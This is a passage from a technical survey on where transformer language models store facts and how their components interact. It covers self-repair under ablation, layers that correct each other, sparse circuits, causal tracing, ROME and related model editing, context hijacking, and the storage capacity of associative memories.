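Rushing and Nanda extended these measurements from special tasks to ordinary text, and from whole layers to single heads. In Pythia-1B, they ablated each head in turn on a million tokens. Many heads showed self-repair, as did heads in GPT-2, other Pythia models and Llama-7B. On average the repair was incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the loss from ablation. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

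Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which the simplified two-layer model leaves out. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual vector. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component changes its output, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

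Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication because the measurements are noisy.

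The choice of ablation matters. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, replacing the head's output with zeros shortened the final vector every time, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text did so 91% of the time. Some apparent self-repair is therefore a side effect of the experiment rather than a backup that the model uses on normal text.

A second source of repair is anti-erasure, in which later neurons stop cancelling an output that is gone. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons can be responsible for much of this. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last feed-forward layer often made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. But different neurons compensate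 on different text. Among the tokens with the most self-repair for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was one of the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of them.

Whether induction circuits repair themselves matters most for the small-model findings. Rushing and Nanda say that, anecdotally, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to. That would make ablations of these heads more trustworthy, including those in which pretrained models lost the ability to continue artificial sequences. However, their measure captures only direct effects on the logits. A previous-token head works mainly by supplying information to other heads, so the measure could miss a backup for that function.

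Rushing and Nanda also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible reason why several layers can do the same job. Under this hypothesis, each layer updates an estimate of the answer to reduce the remaining error. The first head that can do a task therefore leaves less error for later heads with the same ability to correct. The behaviour of the backup name movers fits this well. They present the hypothesis as speculative and note that it doesn't explain why some circuits need particular heads to work in a particular order.

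### Layers that undo each other

Ablation studies don't show how much components cancel each other in an undisturbed model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this on ordinary text by recording the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and computing the cosine similarity between vectors from different layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

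Over about 100,000 tokens, the vectors that neighbouring layers wrote had an average similarity of about −0.2. The similarities would be zero or positive if layers only added new information or reinforced what was there. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. In the most extreme cases, the similarity was −0.4, which means it removes two fifths. The vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions.

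Patrawala and colleagues found this pattern in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where chance cannot easily explain it. Two independent random vectors with 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the similarities below −0.1 that the researchers count as corrections are at least six standard deviations from zero. A fairer comparison uses vectors drawn separately from the layers' real outputs, and a typical correction is still about three standard deviations from what independence would predict.

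The models acquire the pattern during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of pretraining, had appeared by 21% and then strengthened. Both attention and feed-forward layers take part. Patrawala and colleagues' interpretation is that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. Their interventions also indicate that the next layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution.

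The split of 1.4 and −0.4 in the table is therefore plausible, at least for neighbouring layers. It also creates a problem for reading associations out of a single layer. A recall probe may correctly find that a matrix stores a pair, even though the next layer removes part of the matrix's output before any other layer can use it. The measurements compare the whole output of one layer with the whole output of another, so they don't show how often this happens to any particular association.

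GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show systematic correction between neighbouring layers. Heads in GPT-2 still show self-repair, so self-repair doesn't require this correction. Because model families differ in this way, GPT-2, which many circuit studies use, may be a poor guide to how layers interact in newer models.

### Can training keep a mechanism in one place?

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for spreading a mechanism over many heads and layers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to change this by limiting the number of connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

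In the two-head example, this favours the first row of the table. Sharing an association takes non-zero weights in both heads, and when the total number of non-zero weights is fixed, the duplicate leaves fewer for everything else. Sparsity still doesn't determine which head stores the association.

Most of these models had eight layers and a width of 2,048, and all were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance on its task.

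The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. As in the simplified two-layer model, researchers can read from the weights what the head attends to and what it writes.

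The researchers also gave the models a separate, dense table of how often each token follows another, so that the sparse weights didn't have to memorise these frequencies. The feed-forward matrix of the simplified two-layer model had learned the same kind of statistics. The sparse circuits may be clear partly because this large memory was stored separately.

Even so, some mechanisms remained spread out. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, two successive attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to the same coordinate of the residual stream. Setting the second layer's contribution to zero raised the average loss by 0.004. Replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, so most of the second layer's signal was redundant. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several neurons that also had other functions, though much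 less than in ordinary models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports a similar contrast for single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models, including Pythia-70M.

These results show that a transformer can perform simple tasks without spreading the mechanism widely, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser also makes its predictions worse. A larger total improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models to reach the level of the most capable systems.

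Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, because a router selects only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. Gao and colleagues still class these models as dense because almost all their weights are non-zero. They suggest, without testing it, that using only some of the parameters at a time could also reduce superposition. In such a model, the location of a fact would depend on the router as well as the weights, because an expert can supply a fact only for the tokens it receives.

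To learn about ordinary, dense models from sparse ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on predicting colons in code, had a weaker effect.

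The bracket circuit averages a signal over the whole context, so it should fail on very long lists, where the average becomes small. The sparse model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore use the same kind of averaging, spread over more components, although another mechanism with the same weakness would fail in the same way.

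## Are facts stored in particular layers of a large language model?

Language models can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", so something in their weights must connect the two. In models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, lower and middle feed-forward layers play a large role in recalling such facts. Researchers can replace a fact by editing a single feed-forward matrix. But this works nearly as well in layers that don't seem to store the original fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where training stored the fact.

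### Keys and values

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories. In their terms, a neuron's key is the input pattern it matches, and its value is the output vector it adds when that pattern appears. According to *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 work found that each key corresponded to text patterns that people could recognise, and that each value favoured certain words in the vocabulary.

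*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the same layer's output matrix, W_out, as one linear associative memory. The key is the whole list of neuron activations that a subject produces, and the value is the vector that W_out returns for that key, so a fact doesn't need its own neuron.

This is similar to the memories in the two-layer model of Bietti and colleagues, but the key here comes after the non-linear step. The key can therefore be specific to the combination of "Eiffel" and "Tower", which lets W_out store an answer for the tower as well as for each word.

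### Tracing a fact through the layers

To find out where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) recalls facts, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model sees the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that vector is

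IE = P(Seattle | noise, vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half. Restoring vectors in the last layers, just before the prediction, also had a strong effect, as expected. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

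In a further test, the researchers held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their noisy values while they restored the residual stream. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer helped, but it still did when they held the attention outputs instead. So the information restored in the lowest layers seems to affect the model's output through later feed-forward layers.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall properties of a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

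Tracing measures activations, but the claim is about weights. The vector at layer 15 contains everything the layers up to that point have added, so a fact it carries may have come from several of them. Meng and colleagues tested the claim by trying to write new facts into a single matrix.

### Writing a fact into one matrix

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduces Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k\* for the subject (the Space Needle) and a value v\* for its new property (being in Paris).

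To compute the key, the researchers run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", record the neuron activations at the last token, and average them. They then use gradient descent to find the value, a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.

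ROME then changes the matrix W so that it returns v\* for k\*, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible in the least-squares sense. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how keys overlap, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. If keys were uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions, and k\* had length one, the formula would become

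Ŵ = W + v\*k\*ᵀ − (Wk\*)k\*ᵀ

This update adds an outer product for the new pair and subtracts one for whatever the matrix returned before. The addition is the same operation that stores a pair in a small model's memory, and the subtraction is its reverse.

The factor C⁻¹ deals with overlapping keys. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by

(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

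The fraction should be near 1 for the Space Needle in other sentences and near 0 for other buildings. If two subjects have keys of length one with a dot product of 0.3, then without C⁻¹, editing the first would shift the output for the second by 30% as much as the output for the first. Including C⁻¹ would reduce that shift to zero if these were the only two keys in a two-dimensional space. A real matrix handles many more keys than it has dimensions, so some interference remains.

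Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements to which the model assigns low probability. They used 7,500 of its records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

| Share of cases (%), before → after ROME | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| New answer more likely than the true one | 22.2 → 100.0 | 16.3 → 99.9 |
| The same, with the prompt rephrased | 24.7 → 96.4 | 18.6 → 99.1 |
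| True answer still more likely for similar subjects | 78.1 → 75.4 | 83.0 → 78.9 |

Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement also made the new answer more probable than the old one every time, but it did much more damage than ROME to answers about similar subjects. The score for those answers, in the last row, fell to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL and 10.3% in GPT-J. After ROME had changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with the physician Joseph Lister, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, without changing his field to medicine.

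The formula makes Ŵk\* equal to v\* whatever the original matrix stored, so it can't show on its own that W_out held facts in this form before the edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same formula to several linear transformations in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The CounterFact results do show that a subject's key stays similar across sentences and differs enough from the keys of related subjects for a targeted edit. The value is weaker evidence, because ROME searches for a vector that works rather than reading one out of the model.

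Meng and colleagues designed ROME to edit one fact at a time, then developed MEMIT to edit many at once. For a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in spreading the update over several layers. If five layers each add a fifth of the required vector, the residual stream ends up with the same total, provided the partial sums don't change the outputs of the layers in between. The new fact then has no single location. The same ambiguity arises whenever several components add to one stream.

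### Does editing work best where tracing finds the fact?

Editing and tracing agreed on average, which Meng and colleagues took as support for their account. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the subject's last token, and edits at around layer 18, within the region found by tracing, generalized best to rephrased prompts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the two also agree for individual facts. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT normally edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9 of this model's 28, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

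Next, they used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and measured success by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. If editing worked by replacing the stored fact, the score should be higher in layers where tracing finds a stronger effect. In most layers the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was near zero, and at layer 6 it was slightly negative (−0.13).

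| Used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with less effective editing methods and with other measures of success, including how well edits carried over to rephrased prompts. Results were also similar with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another method of localisation.

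Inserting a false fact might have little to do with where the true one is stored, so they also tried tasks that knowing the location ought to help with, such as erasing or strengthening the true fact. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

The link was clearest when the model was fine-tuned to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject, as in tracing. Tracing then explained about 3% more of the variance, but an early or middle layer was still the better choice regardless of the tracing results.

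Restoring several layers at once also limits how precisely tracing can locate a fact. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring layers at a time, so a strong effect at layer 10 could come from any of layers 8 to 12. But editing five layers at once to match this window didn't improve the agreement between tracing and editing results, and neither did restricting the analysis to facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

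### Why an edit can succeed in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose layer 17 adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" after a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. An edit to layer 6 that adds 7 to the logit of "Rome" changes the answer without altering the weights in layer 17. ROME runs all the other layers while it searches for its value vector, so it can find one strong enough to outweigh their contributions.

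On this view, many layers could store a fact, and training happens to use some of them. Meng and colleagues conjecture something similar about the middle layers, and cite a finding that changing the order of transformer layers has little effect on behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite a conflicting finding, that arbitrarily swapping layers greatly damages performance. This makes it surprising that a fact can enter the stream at so many points, and Hase and colleagues leave the explanation to later work.

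They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it helped reveal the role of early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. In their view, finding where activations carry a fact, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. A method can work well for one of these problems and be uninformative about the other. They also caution that their results cover short English prompts and may not extend to models larger than GPT-J.

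An inserted fact may also be stored quite differently from a learned one. ROME writes a fact into a single matrix as a single outer product, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this rank-one form can help identify the edited layer. Ordinary training builds up a fact through many small updates to the whole network, so there is no reason to expect a learned fact to have such a compact form.

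Some later work on editing doesn't trace facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and, in a smaller experiment, in Llama-2-7b, editing the layer that an editing library sets by default. Researchers also haven't settled which part of the layer to edit. Jia and colleagues describe 2024 work by Qiu and others, which found that updating a feed-forward layer's keys was generally more effective than updating its values. ROME changes only the matrix that holds the values.

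According to Barez and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT had substantial side effects on models' general abilities, and the newer editors AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced them. The newer editors give better control over what a model says, but they don't settle where the original fact was stored, for the same reason that ROME's success didn't. Barez and colleagues likewise treat localisation as a starting point, because a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

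### Do single neurons hold facts?

Dai and colleagues made a more specific claim in 2022, that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons" in the feed-forward layers. Their method gives each neuron an attribution score. It raises the neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value w̄ and adds up how the probability P of the right answer responds:

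α = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(γw̄)/∂w) dγ

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method to look for grammar instead of facts. For each grammatical pattern, they kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts, then raised or lowered the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remained. Because this search always ends with a few neurons, the small number is not by itself evidence that the model stores something in a few places.

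BERT is a model that predicts missing words, and its standard versions have 110 and 340 million parameters. In BERT, the search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of singular and plural words. Grammatical number is therefore as localised as facts are, by the standard that Dai and colleagues used for facts. Niu and colleagues also found that editing such neurons shifted the probabilities but rarely changed which answer was most probable. Meng and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-2 XL. After knowledge-neuron edits, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit.

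Niu and colleagues then applied stricter tests to ROME. If an edit changes the model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. If an edit changes the answer for what a dentist does about "toothache", it should also change the answer for "tooth pain". ROME failed both tests. In earlier tests by Yao and colleagues, edits carried over to simple rephrasings about 90% of the time, but to consequences of the edited fact only about 50% of the time. For instance, after an edit that moves someone's studies from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should answer that he studied in Boston, not Dublin.

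Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Their results count against calling a neuron or a matrix entry a piece of knowledge, but they are less of a problem for the associative-memory account. An outer product vuᵀ returns v when given u. Given v, it returns v(uᵀv), which is close to zero if the vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the reverse fact needs a second outer product. Meng and colleagues likewise say that their method needs two edits to change a fact in both directions. A synonym produces a different key, so an edit affects it only to the extent that the two keys overlap.

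The grammar results don't contradict the account either. The feed-forward matrix in the two-layer model stored which character tends to follow which, and there is no reason to expect a matrix that stores such pairs to handle facts and grammar differently. But the account has to be revised, because changing one pair doesn't update everything the model would say about a subject.

### Recall in several steps

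If a fact isn't stored in one place, several components may produce it together. Jia and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Geva and colleagues blocked feed-forward or attention layers while a model answered questions about a subject. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at its position, and attention in the upper layers then extracts the attribute needed to answer the question.

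This division is useful because a transformer processes each word without access to the words after it. When the model processes "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the rest of the prompt could be about the tower's city, height or material, so the early layers have to supply several attributes at that position. The model can select the city only at the end of the prompt. The connection between "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" therefore depends on both the weights that add the attribute and the weights that select it.

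This agrees with the broad outline that Meng and colleagues proposed, but it also gives the later attention layers a part in recall, and ROME does not edit those layers. It helps explain why an edit at the subject's last token can work, since the edit changes what the later attention layers find there. Jia and colleagues report that Yao and others went further in 2024 by ablating the connections between components to identify "knowledge circuits" that combine attention heads with feed-forward layers.

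Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2024 that several components each add part of the answer. For example, suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". Components that respond to the subject add 2 to the logits of "Paris", "France" and "iron", while components that respond to "country" add 2 to those of "France", "Japan" and "Egypt". "France" then gets the highest total, 4, while the other four words get 2 each, even though no single component raises "France" above all the other words.

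No single layer stores "France" in this example. Ablating the part that responds to "country" would leave "France" tied with "Paris" and "iron", which could suggest that this part held the fact. Ablating the part that responds to the subject instead would leave "France" tied with "Japan" and "Egypt", which could suggest that the subject part held it.

Even a purely linear memory could do this, because when only one word fits both the subject and the relation, it doesn't need to store a separate answer for the pair.

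### Changing the context without changing the fact

If recall adds up clues from the prompt, it should be possible to change the answer by adding other words to the prompt. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) call this context hijacking in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". When the prompt first states that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago, GPT-2 answers "Chicago", although the added sentence is true.

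Gemma-2B, with 2 billion parameters, made the same mistake. A version trained to follow instructions made it only after an extra sentence about the Chicago river was added, and LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, changed its answer after eight repetitions of the statement. Jiang and colleagues also put "Do not think of Guam" before prompts from the CounterFact dataset, up to five times, replacing "Guam" with the wrong answer listed for each prompt. This clearly raised the share of prompts on which the wrong answer became more likely than the true one, and more repetitions raised it further.

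Jiang and colleagues argue that the model isn't simply copying a word from the prompt, because related words can have the same effect. Mentioning "France", for instance, can lead a model to answer "French". This rules out copying a token, but the model might still be copying a concept, since some attention heads in models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters carry the meaning of a whole word rather than its exact tokens.

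To study how an associative memory could behave this way, Jiang and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer on an artificial task. Every token stands for a list of m yes-or-no properties, so there are 2ᵐ tokens. The context contains tokens that resemble a hidden target, and the model has to name the target. Jiang and colleagues show that the following value matrix solves the task, given a long enough context without random tokens:

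W_V = Σₜ eₜ (Σ_{t′ ∈ N(t)} e_{t′})ᵀ

Here eₜ is the embedding of token t, and N(t) contains the tokens that differ from t in exactly one property. Many inputs map to the same output in this setting, whereas the two-layer model paired each input with one output. Attention simply averages the context.

With three properties, the neighbours of 000 are 001, 010 and 100. If the context consists of these three tokens and the embeddings are orthonormal, 000 scores 1, 111 scores 0, and no other token scores more than 2/3. Adding four neighbours of 111 (011, 101, and 110 twice) lowers the score of 000 to 3/7 and raises that of 111 to 4/7, the highest of any token. All three neighbours of 000 are still in the context, but the four neighbours of 111 outnumber them.

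The trained value matrices were close to this construction, and replacing them with the hand-written version didn't reduce accuracy significantly. Trained models also made errors when Jiang and colleagues added misleading clues by mixing the contexts of two targets. So the one-layer model has a matrix that stores a known list of pairs.

The connection to language models is looser. The artificial task ignores word order and has no word for "not", so it can't distinguish saying that the tower is in Chicago from saying that it isn't. The instruction-trained Gemma model could use "not" to some extent, which the one-layer model can't do. Jiang and colleagues say that their result only partially explains hijacking. They didn't test commercial models, and all the models they tested are small by 2026 standards.

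The language-model results matter for localisation even without the one-layer theory. Causal tracing and ROME both start from a short prompt that the model answers correctly. If a few true sentences added to the prompt can change that answer, the output depends on more than the weights that hold the fact, and tracing on one prompt may miss components that matter on another.

### How does the lookup itself work?

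Finding the layers that enrich a subject would not explain how their weights do it. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer this early lookup neuron by neuron and largely failed.

Part of the difficulty is that names consist of several tokens. Imagine four athletes: Anna Reed and Ruth Cole play tennis, while Anna Cole and Ruth Reed play golf. Suppose a linear memory gives each name a number D, its score for tennis minus its score for golf. To get all four athletes right, it would need

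D(Anna) + D(Reed) > 0 and D(Ruth) + D(Cole) > 0

D(Anna) + D(Cole) < 0 and D(Ruth) + D(Reed) < 0

The two inequalities in the first line add up to show that the sum of the four numbers is positive, but the two in the second line add up to show that the same sum is negative. Because of this contradiction, no linear memory of the separate names can store these facts, so a non-linear step has to combine the names first. A network can do that in many ways, and each neuron may help look up many people.

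Researchers can test whether they understand such lookups by writing the weights themselves. An open challenge from 2026 sets this task for a small network with one hidden layer, which must return a label for each pair of input tokens. The labels are assigned at random, so the network can only memorise them. The aim is to store as many facts as a trained network of the same size, without using gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser.

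A first solution assigns each label a set of neurons that stay at zero for every fact with that label. These neurons have negative output weights to their label, so the right label scores zero. A wrong label scores below zero as long as at least one of its neurons is active. When 90% accuracy was required, trained networks stored almost ten times as many facts as this hand-written solution. When the researchers wrote only the input weights by hand and trained the output weights, fully trained networks still stored about 3.5 times as many.

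The trained networks also seemed to use a different method, representing facts as patterns of active neurons. Closing the gap in capacity would therefore not prove that the hand-written weights work like the trained ones. The network in the challenge also receives two clean tokens, whereas a feed-forward layer in a large model receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers at that position.

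## Do the storage limits derived for small models hold for larger ones?

With random embeddings, the number of associations a matrix can store grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. Researchers who trained larger language models on synthetic facts found that the number of facts stored grows with the number of parameters in a similar way. But this is weak evidence that the larger models use associative memories, because any storage method that uses its bits efficiently scales the same way.

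### How many pairs fit in one matrix?

Take n pairs of random vectors of length one in d dimensions, with a different output for every input, and store them all at strength 1 in a matrix W, as a plain sum of outer products. The score of output j for input i is then

vⱼᵀWuᵢ = Σₖ (vⱼᵀvₖ)(uₖᵀuᵢ)

For the right output, the term with k = i equals 1 and everything else is noise. A wrong output gets only noise. Nearly all of its n terms are products of two independent overlaps, each with a typical size of 1/√d, so a typical product has a size of 1/d. The products have random signs and partly cancel, which gives their sum a typical size of √n/d. (Two of the terms contain only one overlap and are larger, but they matter little when n is much greater than d.)

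The right output has to beat all the wrong ones. The largest of n normally distributed numbers is about √(2 ln n) times their typical size, so the largest wrong score is roughly

√(2 ln n) · √n/d

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to explain why the capacity of such a matrix includes a logarithm. If d is 1,000, the matrix has a million weights. The largest wrong score is then about 0.43 at n = 10,000, where recall works, and about 1.5 at n = 100,000, where recall fails.

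The right scores also vary around 1, by about √n/d. Among 10,000 inputs, the lowest right score is about 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, which is still above the highest wrong scores. The two meet at 0.5 when d² = 8n ln n, which for d = 1,000 is at about 13,200 pairs. Barnfield and colleagues prove that for large n the plain sum recalls every pair as long as d² is above 8n ln n.

Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 quadruples the number of weights and raises the limit by a factor of 3.5, to about 46,500 pairs. Storage therefore grows nearly in proportion to the number of weights.

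### What the best matrix can do

Training can find better matrices than the plain sum. Barnfield and colleagues found that some d × d matrix gives every right answer the highest score if d² is above 2n ln n, but none does if d² is below that. The plain sum therefore needs about four times as many weights as the best matrix.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, explain where the factor of four comes from. The plain sum produces right scores that vary widely, so their average has to be about twice the highest wrong score for the lowest one to exceed that wrong score. In the best matrix, all the right scores lie just above the highest wrong score. Their average can then be half as high relative to the noise, so the matrix can store about four times as many pairs. The researchers saw this pattern in matrices of width 150 they trained with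 Adam.

A matrix inside a language model may not need to rank the right answer first, since later layers can refine its output. Barnfield and colleagues therefore also studied a looser criterion, in which the right answer's score only has to exceed the average score of the top wrong answers. If that average is taken over the top 1% of wrong answers, a right answer that meets the criterion is sure to rank in the top 1%.

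| What the matrix has to achieve | Condition for large n | Pairs at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum ranks every right answer first | 8n ln n below d² | 13,200 |
| Best matrix ranks every right answer first | 2n ln n below d² | 46,500 |
| Best matrix puts nearly every right answer in the top 1% | n below 0.12d² is enough | 123,000 |

These conditions are exact only in the limit of very large matrices, and real matrices approach that limit slowly as they grow. The matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained stored more pairs than the second condition allows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the table's figure of 46,500 to about 67,000.

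An attention head is more restricted because its matrices are products of thin factors. Giorlandino and colleagues derive the limit for this case too. With an inner dimension of a quarter of d, the limit on n ln n falls from 0.50d² to 0.31d². For a width of 4,096 and an inner dimension of 128, their formula gives a limit of about 83,000 pairs. With those dimensions, the hand-built factors of Bietti and colleagues would fail at 50,000 pairs. This is below the limit, so the failure comes from how the factors are constructed rather than from the head's low rank.

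### Shared answers and rare facts

So far every input has had its own output, but many facts share an answer. Thousands of people, for example, were born in the same city. Suppose that 10,000 inputs share five outputs, 2,000 each, with d still at 1,000. For any input, the score for each wrong output now includes 2,000 overlaps of about 0.03 each. These add up to a typical size of 1.4, which is larger than the signal of 1, so the plain sum fails at a load that it handled easily when all the outputs were different.

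*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2024) found that the matrix can store only about d pairs in this case. The capacity is this low because the scores of the five outputs depend on W only through five vectors of length d. These vectors contain 5,000 numbers in total, while W has a million weights.

The same study asks how errors decline when some facts are much rarer than others. It assumes that the input of rank x has a frequency proportional to x^(−α), with α above 1, which is a common approximation for words in text. With T training examples and a well-chosen matrix, the share of wrong answers then scales as

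d^(−(α−1)) + T^(−(1−1/α))

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term comes from limited memory. A matrix that stores only the d or so most frequent pairs gets the others wrong, and those make up a share of about d^(−(α−1)) of the data. The second term comes from limited data. Inputs with a frequency below about 1/T have probably not appeared in training, and together they account for a share of about T^(−(1−1/α)). If α is 2, halving the first term takes twice the width, and halving the second takes four times the data.

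This result requires the matrix to store the frequent pairs at equal strength and leave out the rest. If it instead stores each pair with a strength proportional to its frequency, as a single gradient step on a very large batch would, the memory term for α = 2 falls only as d^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the width. In simulations with 100 inputs and five outputs, Cabannes and colleagues found that small batches, large steps, Adam and layer normalisation all helped. They think Adam and layer normalisation even out the strengths of the pairs. All these limits assume fixed random embeddings. When the researchers also trained the embeddings, two dimensions were enough to get all 100 inputs right.

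*A Tale of Tails* (2024) adds a third quantity to this law, a rarity cutoff beyond which inputs no longer appear in the training data, as can happen when a model is trained on text that other models generated. With such a cutoff, the improvement from more data or a larger matrix tapers off.

### Storing facts in a one-layer transformer

A language model has to find the subject and the relation in a text before it can look up a fact. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* turns this into a synthetic task. Each sequence contains one subject and one relation among noise tokens, and the model has to predict the answer at the end. With S subjects and R relations, there are SR facts. Each relation has at most D possible answers, and no two relations share an answer, just as no capital is also a currency.

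The paper proves that a single attention layer can solve the task without a feed-forward layer. Its key-query matrices store which tokens are subjects or relations, so the heads ignore the noise. Its value-output matrices pair each subject and each relation with all of its answers. Only the right answer is paired with both the subject and the relation, as "France" was in the Eiffel Tower example.

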